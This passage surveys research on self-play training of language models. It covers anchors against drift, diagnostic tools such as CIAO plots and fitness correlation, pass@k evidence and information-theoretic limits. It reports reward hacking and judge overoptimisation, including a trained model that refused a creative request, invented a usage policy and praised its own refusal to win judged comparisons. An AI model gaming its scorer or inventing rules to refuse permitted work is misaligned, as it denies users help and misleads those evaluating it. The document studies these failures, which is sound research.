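Slowing the judge's updates was the most effective single change that didn't require ground truth. Freezing the judge preserved its accuracy but hardly improved the policy, perhaps because accuracy over all 4,096 sequences matters less than accuracy on the few best ones. Averaging judges mainly prevented one unusually bad run. The experiment shows that a judge can drift this way, but because it has no language and no challenger, it doesn't show how quickly a real judge would drift or whether the same remedies would work.

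### What each anchor holds still

| Anchor | What stays fixed | What can still drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen reward model | The scoring rule | Answers and tasks, towards cases it scores wrongly |
| KL penalty | Closeness to the starting model's behaviour | Anything the model already does occasionally |
| Human-written prompts | The requests, or their starting points | Answers, and the meaning of rewritten requests |
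| Written rubrics | The stated criteria | How a judge applies them, and anything they omit |
| Periodic human relabelling | Nothing permanently, but it corrects the scorer on recent answers | Behaviour between rounds, and the choice of tasks |

Most of the evidence on these anchors comes from training on fixed prompts, often with an answer key or a stronger model used as ground truth. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in subjects with a verifier. How well the anchors would keep a challenger aligned with human values over a long run is therefore mostly conjecture.

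A model trained against a frozen reward model typically improves for a while, then gets worse by human standards as its reward keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this pattern. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern with judges that scored answers directly. When the judges reasoned before scoring, a stronger model also rated the trained models' answers highly, but one of those models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and praise its own refusal. These answers won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the usual judge. A benchmark marked by a model can therefore miss this failure entirely, which is a reason for caution about the gains from Language Self-Play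 and *SCOPE*.

Frozen scorers don't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge once so that its confidence matched its accuracy, then froze it. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the solver's true accuracy, which could be measured because the tasks had an answer key. The setup had no challenger looking for the judge's weaknesses.

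A KL penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't repair the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving an answer that exploits the scorer and earns 1 more than any other answer. Fully optimising the penalised objective, with penalty weight $\beta$, multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.3$ its probability rises only to about 3%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 96%. If the exploit earned 4 more instead of 1, its probability would exceed 99% even with $\beta = 0.3$. The penalty can therefore fail when a reward has rare but very large errors, a problem that Pu and colleagues also mention.

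Experiments suggest that the penalty helps but has limits. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it worked fairly well but was less effective than the paper's own method when the reward model was weak. The penalty can also prevent good changes. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in a setting where training had been steering the model away from an exploit. For a challenger, the penalty keeps queries close to what the starting model would write, which may differ from what users would ask.

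Human-written prompts address that last problem. Self-RedTeam's starting requests play a similar role, though they come from a dataset rather than real users. The attacker rewrites them and earns a bonus for keeping each one's purpose. When it trained against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept that purpose, which shows how easily tasks can drift from their source. But human-written prompts don't protect the standard for judging answers, since Zhou's model answered questions from an existing collection and still learned to fool its judge.

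Written rubrics make judges more accurate on a fixed test. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge, and rubrics raised the accuracy of every model, in one case from 36% to 75%. But higher test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to train against. Liu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics from the stronger model, and the policies trained with those judges still did poorly when the stronger model evaluated them.

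With periodic human relabelling, people compare the model's latest answers, and the trainer updates the reward model before continuing. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this effective but expensive and slow. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that models exploited the reward less in later rounds, as it came closer to the true preferences. However, some ways of restarting the model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Their controlled benchmark had no challenger. In self-play, people would also have to label answers to real users' requests, because even perfect labels on the challenger's latest queries wouldn't show that those queries no longer resembled anything users ask.

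## Where the explanations part, and what the evidence says

A stalled self-play loop looks much the same whichever explanation is right. Its pass rates stay near their target and its rewards look healthy, but its scores on outside evaluations have stopped rising. Researchers disagree about how to tell progress from drift, whether self-play adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable, and whether an anchor limits what the loop can achieve.

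### Telling progress from drift

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed the best-known tool from coevolution, the CIAO plot (short for "current individual versus ancestral opponents"). It gets around the problem that scores from different generations aren't comparable. After a run, the experimenter plays the best individual of each generation in population A against population B's best individuals from that generation and every earlier one. Each result becomes a square in a grid, darker the more decisively A wins. Each row shows the results for one individual from A, with older opponents further to the left.

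If A has improved steadily, every row darkens smoothly towards the older opponents. If the populations cycle at a regular pace, diagonal stripes appear, because a champion beats opponents from a few generations back, loses to somewhat older ones, and beats even older ones.

Cartlidge found 22 real plots in the literature. Eight had the smooth shading of progress, four were almost uniform, and ten looked like tartan, with irregular blocks and sharp edges. None had regular stripes. Some researchers had read tartan as a sign of cycling, so Cartlidge tested this on rock-paper-scissors. When each player was just three probabilities, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had regular stripes. When each player was a small decision-making machine that one mutation could change abruptly, the populations cycled irregularly and the plot was tartan. The plot was also tartan when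 the same machines reproduced at random, with no selection for better results.

So cycling and aimless wandering look the same on a tartan plot. Cartlidge told them apart by recording the order of events. Under selection, whenever one population took up rock, the other responded with paper. This order did not appear under random reproduction.

A smooth CIAO plot can also be misleading. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who compared individuals evolved against a hall of fame with individuals evolved only against current opponents. The hall-of-fame group was better at beating its own ancestors, which is what a CIAO plot measures, but in the more complex settings it did worse when the two groups competed against each other.

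#### Objective fitness correlation

Another tool, the objective fitness correlation, measures whether the loop's scores rank candidates in the order that the real goal would. The experimenter scores each candidate twice, once on the current tests and once on all possible tests, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the current tests are a reliable guide, 0 means they are useless, and a negative value means they tend to give worse candidates higher scores.

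Suppose a trainer has four saved solvers with these pass rates, in per cent:

| Solver | Real tasks | Early challenger's tasks | Late challenger's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Correlation with real tasks | | 0.99 | −0.80 |

Both challengers' tasks average 55%, so the average pass rate gives no warning that the late tasks now reward the worst solver.

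Yo and de Jong could calculate the correlation exactly, because their nine-cell problem has only 512 tests. They evolved 100 rules against 64 tests for 200 generations, and averaged ten runs. The correlation started high and then fell, and in single runs it sometimes went negative. Their explanation is that the first tests represented the whole set well because they were a random sample, but selection then pushed the tests in a particular direction. The correlation stayed highest for the method that gave tests extra credit for rare distinctions. It also differed between two methods whose best rules were about equally good.

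That closely resembles drift, in a setting where the real goal was known. But this may not happen on every problem. On a second problem, determining whether a string of six bits has an odd number of 1s, the correlation had no clear pattern. Yo and de Jong suspect that the candidate programs were a biased sample from the start, because they began small and grew.

#### The same tools for language models

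A language-model trainer can save checkpoints (copies of the weights) during a run and play them against one another. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) does this for a solver and an auditor that trained alongside it. Each of eight saved solvers was paired with each of eight saved auditors, and a fixed evaluator scored all 64 pairs on 200 tasks. The solvers' average score across auditors rose almost steadily, but the auditors' average across solvers peaked at 0.197 by iteration 22 and had fallen to 0.173 by iteration 79. The best pair was the last solver with the auditor from iteration 22. A trainer who tested only solvers and auditors from the same iteration could have missed that the auditor had stopped improving.

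Without a fixed evaluator, cross-play between solvers and challengers has the same weakness as a CIAO plot. In the code-repair experiments by Choi and colleagues, it would have shown a healthy arms race even though the solver was getting worse at fixing bugs that people had helped create.

Two additions help. A fixed in-domain probe is a set of verified tasks of the kind the loop trains on, which never enters training. It catches false gains and some forgetting, and it is more sensitive than a broad benchmark average, which hid a collapse in the runs by Pu and colleagues. The trainer also needs scores on real tasks, kept separate by source, since a gain on one source can cancel a loss on another. Together the measures suggest a diagnosis:

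| Newer solvers on older challengers' tasks | In-domain probe | Real tasks | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Better | Better | Progress |
| Better | Better | Flat or worse | Drift |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Forgetting or general collapse |
| Better, by majority vote | Worse | Worse | Agreement on wrong answers |

Opinions differ on how much of this a trainer could do without. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues argue that self-confirming rewards, collapsing outputs and narrowing curricula all show up in metrics the loop already tracks. They think another failure, "frame lock-in", does not. In frame lock-in, the scores are accurate and the tasks varied, but the loop keeps training the model toward a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. If they're right, internal monitoring cannot replace the real tasks.

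Nobody seems to have measured how early each tool would give warning. A trainer could start several identical runs, remove the anchor from half of them at a known step, and see which number moves first. In further runs, the trainer could also shuffle the challenger's rewards at random, like Cartlidge's random reproduction, to see what the plots look like when nothing is steering the tasks. The correlation would be worth computing if it falls well before the real-task scores do. Otherwise, the trainer might as well just test on real tasks.

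### New ability or greater reliability

Most self-play papers report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a task with pass rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model gets one task right half the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After training, it gets the easier task right 90% of the time and the harder one only 0.1% of the time. The averages over the two tasks are:

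| Attempts per task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the untrained model solves more problems when each gets 64 attempts. Researchers who find this crossover in real models conclude that training has made the model favor answers it already sometimes gave, at the expense of rarer ones.

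*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after ordinary reinforcement learning with a verifier, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that training made the model more reliable but helped it solve essentially no problems it couldn't already solve. The fall in pass@64 is weak evidence by itself. The two scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test was one year's AIME (30 problems across two exams), the fall amounts to one problem.

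*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems for which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's most probable answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, but it was already right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. The paper also reports restarting a run from an apparent plateau. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when badly formatted answers counted, so a short run can miss gains of this kind.

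In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) measured pass@k under self-play itself, comparing Absolute Zero models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with their starting models on programming and mathematics. Self-play helped at small $k$ and the starting models did better at large $k$, but the difference at large $k$ was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that the starting model's abilities still limit self-play, although self-play preserves variety better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. The difference at large $k$ is weak support for either claim because it could be due to chance.

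They also argue theoretically that training can't produce solutions to which the starting model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. The practical limit is how rare a correct solution can be before training fails to find it. If training raised the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, a user would reasonably call that a new ability.

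The best evidence for new ability comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Throughout training, the researchers retested problems that the starting model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some were later solved, both among problems like the training set and on a separate benchmark. Luck would explain some of these successes. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256 without any training.

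A second experiment in the paper, which restricted training updates to problems with a particular success rate, avoids that objection. Updates from problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both tests, while updates from problems with higher success rates could lower it, with larger drops as the success rate rose. Ordinary training can therefore add some abilities and lose others, so a falling average doesn't prove that it added none. Many challenger-solver loops discard tasks that the solver always fails, which removes impossible and badly worded tasks but perhaps also ones that would have extended what the solver can do.

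A little help can make such tasks usable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that looks for problems at the edge of a model's ability and has a teacher guide the model on a few of them, so that reinforcement learning has some successful attempts to learn from. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. But the teacher supplies outside information, so the result doesn't show what a loop could do without that help.

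The most suggestive result for self-play is still the theorem-proving run by Bailey and colleagues, which proved theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never had, though with twice as many attempts. Much of the other evidence doesn't show whether the model gained new ability or became more reliable. For example, most of the scores that Liu and colleagues report for SPICE come from the model's single most probable answer to each question, and either change could raise those scores.

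A decisive experiment would use theorems or programs, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass. It would give an untrained model, a model trained on curated problems, and a self-play solver the same total number of attempts, including those used in training. Counting gains and losses separately would show whether self-play solves problems that the other two don't, or only solves the same ones sooner.

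### Whether an anchor limits what the loop can reach

Before asking what an anchor might prevent, it helps to know what a loop could do without one. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) sets out a formal limit. Let $X$ be the capability the trainer wants, $P_t$ the model's weights at round $t$, and $Q_t$ the training data that the model generates from those weights. The next weights $P_{t+1}$ depend only on $P_t$, $Q_t$ and chance. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

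$$I(X; P_{t+1}) \le I(X; P_t, Q_t) = I(X; P_t)$$

The generated data add nothing about $X$ that the weights didn't already contain. For example, a model that is unsure whether a shop closes at five or six can write itself a thousand questions about opening hours and vote on the answers, but it will become more certain without learning when the shop closes. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that sampling errors and limited capacity usually make each round slightly worse than the last.

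Both papers exempt loops that receive an outside signal, such as fresh data or the results of a fixed verifier. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter, so it isn't closed in this sense. R-Zero is much closer to a closed loop, but it still improved.

There is no contradiction, because the inequality limits information, not performance. Suppose the capability is multiplying two particular numbers. Their product is fixed, so in this theory it has no uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero before and after training. The inequality therefore holds even if the model goes from never getting the product right to always getting it right.

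Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, base a reply on this gap. They note that AlphaZero learned from a short set of rules and a short algorithm, yet became a large network with superhuman skill. Classical theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could immediately work out every consequence of the rules, as no real learner can. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules about cells on a grid produce shapes that travel and collide. An unlimited observer could just run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning how the shapes behave, and that knowledge is new to it.

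Epiplexity, their measure of such knowledge, underlies the learnable information gain that Liu and colleagues want self-play loops to maintain. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity does not account for relevance to any particular task, so a loop could generate a lot of it and still drift.

The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which casts doubt on runaway self-improvement, accepts that more computation can bring out consequences already implicit in fixed data, up to the limit of what the data contain. Proofs and programs have many such consequences, but the shop's closing time, or what an upset customer wants to hear, has to come from outside the data.

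Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade but that no practical system needs to run one, and that nobody has established how little outside grounding is enough. They describe one experiment, the Mirror Loop, in which models criticised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information from round to round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round got the process moving again. That is encouraging, but the models were only revising answers, not being trained.

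#### A fence or a direction

Some anchors clearly do limit how much a model can improve. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses methods such as SPIN, in which a model learns to make its answers indistinguishable from a set of reference answers, and proves that this training shrinks a mathematical distance between the model and the source of those answers. Once the distance is zero, the model has nothing left to learn, so it can't surpass its references.

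That argument applies to anchors that supply answers to copy. A solver that earns reward from a proof checker or a test suite can do better than any example it has seen. *SPIRAL* (2025) offers some evidence from a related kind of self-play, where a model plays games against itself under fixed rules. On all eight reasoning benchmarks, this training outperformed imitation of 25,000 expert games played by a 32-billion-parameter model. Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in other ways too, so something other than a ceiling on imitation could explain the result.

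An anchor's effect on a challenger seems to depend heavily on whether it is in the reward or the prompt. In *CompassPlay*'s programming experiments, mathematics problems steered the challenger's reward but never appeared in its prompts. The anchor can't have been keeping the challenger's tasks close to those problems, since the tasks were in a different subject. In the theorem-proving version, the challenger saw a reference theorem in its prompt, and without a novelty reward most of its output was near-copies.

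Documents can widen the range of tasks a challenger writes. The challenger in *SCOPE* searches through several documents before writing a task, and a gate checks that the task is grounded in its source and names things the solver can find. The tasks can therefore depend on facts that no copy of the model knew. According to the information argument, this can't happen in a closed loop.

In one code-repair result, however, an anchor probably did narrow the solver. With only human bugs in the reference set, the solver fixed slightly fewer of the stronger model's bugs than it did with no anchor. Chen and colleagues mention a similar effect in automated research, where records of earlier failures sped up agents on open-ended tasks but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

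*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points on a graph, with lines between those of similar meaning. A challenger rewarded for staying close to a fixed set of theorems can't move far on this graph. A challenger that starts from the same set but is rewarded for steps beyond what the solver can already prove could move much further, provided the points connect. It could also drift into needlessly complicated theorems, a problem Chen and Li try to reduce with a diversity measure that accounts for similarity between neighbours.

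A trainer could test which explanation is right by running four copies of a loop. Three would use the same reference set, one in the challenger's prompt, one in its reward, and one in the filter that admits tasks. The fourth would use no references. The test would include some tasks close to the references and others in the same field but well beyond them. If an anchor helps with the close tasks but hurts with the distant ones, it is confining the curriculum to the area around the references. If it helps with both, it is guiding the curriculum in a direction that extends beyond them.

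### Model size, run length and equal compute

Most of the evidence on all three questions comes from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on code or mathematics for a few rounds. Companies train far larger models, and Chen and colleagues note that outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish. Results from small models may not apply to larger ones. The stronger setting of vocabulary dropout helped the larger of two models but hurt the smaller, and Tool-R0's smaller models levelled off while a larger one kept improving.

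A few studies have been larger or longer. Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for 200 rounds. Wei and colleagues trained Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, to plant and repair bugs in real software. Its scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of fixing reported problems in real projects. Both tests present problems as written descriptions, which the solver had never seen in self-play.

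Their comparison with human data is among the fairest available, because the self-play model and the baseline had the same training settings and software environments. The baseline learned from problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model performed better throughout training. It also beat a model trained only on bugs saved from an earlier self-play run, which suggests that the changing curriculum helped. People still shaped that curriculum through the challenger's prompt. With plain instructions, the challenger planted trivial one-line bugs, while instructions to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

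Equal settings don't guarantee equal compute, however. A loop has to write tasks, test them and throw many away. If one task in four passes the difficulty filter, and measuring difficulty takes eight attempts, the loop makes 32 attempts for every eight that train the solver. A fixed collection of problems also takes work, but people did most of it before training began.

In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a team of three roles and a single agent the same number of model calls to improve their prompts, without training any weights. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task during testing. A challenger is also an extra role, so its benefit could shrink in the same way if the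 number of model calls were fixed.

*GameSmith* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison of training data. With the same number of tokens, training on examples of play from computer-generated games improved reasoning more than training on other reasoning data for three of four models. For the fourth, the other data was better by 5.8 points. Self-play after training on the game examples added 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for a 9-billion-parameter one, so most of the improvement in this case came before self-play started.

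Longer runs also need a control group. Chen and colleagues cite a programming study in which pass@1 rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though a sound verifier marked every answer and the tasks did not shift. If the training had included a challenger, it would have been an obvious explanation for the collapse. Comparison with a run on fixed tasks, using the same number of steps and the same total compute, would show how much of a late decline the challenger causes.

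*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) argues that self-play moves the work of curation into the anchor rather than removing it. It recommends that researchers publish the anchor, the selection rule, the verifier, the policy for reusing old tasks and the failures they saw, along with the usual scores. With those details and a full count of the compute, other researchers could at least tell whether two loops reached the same score for the same reason.
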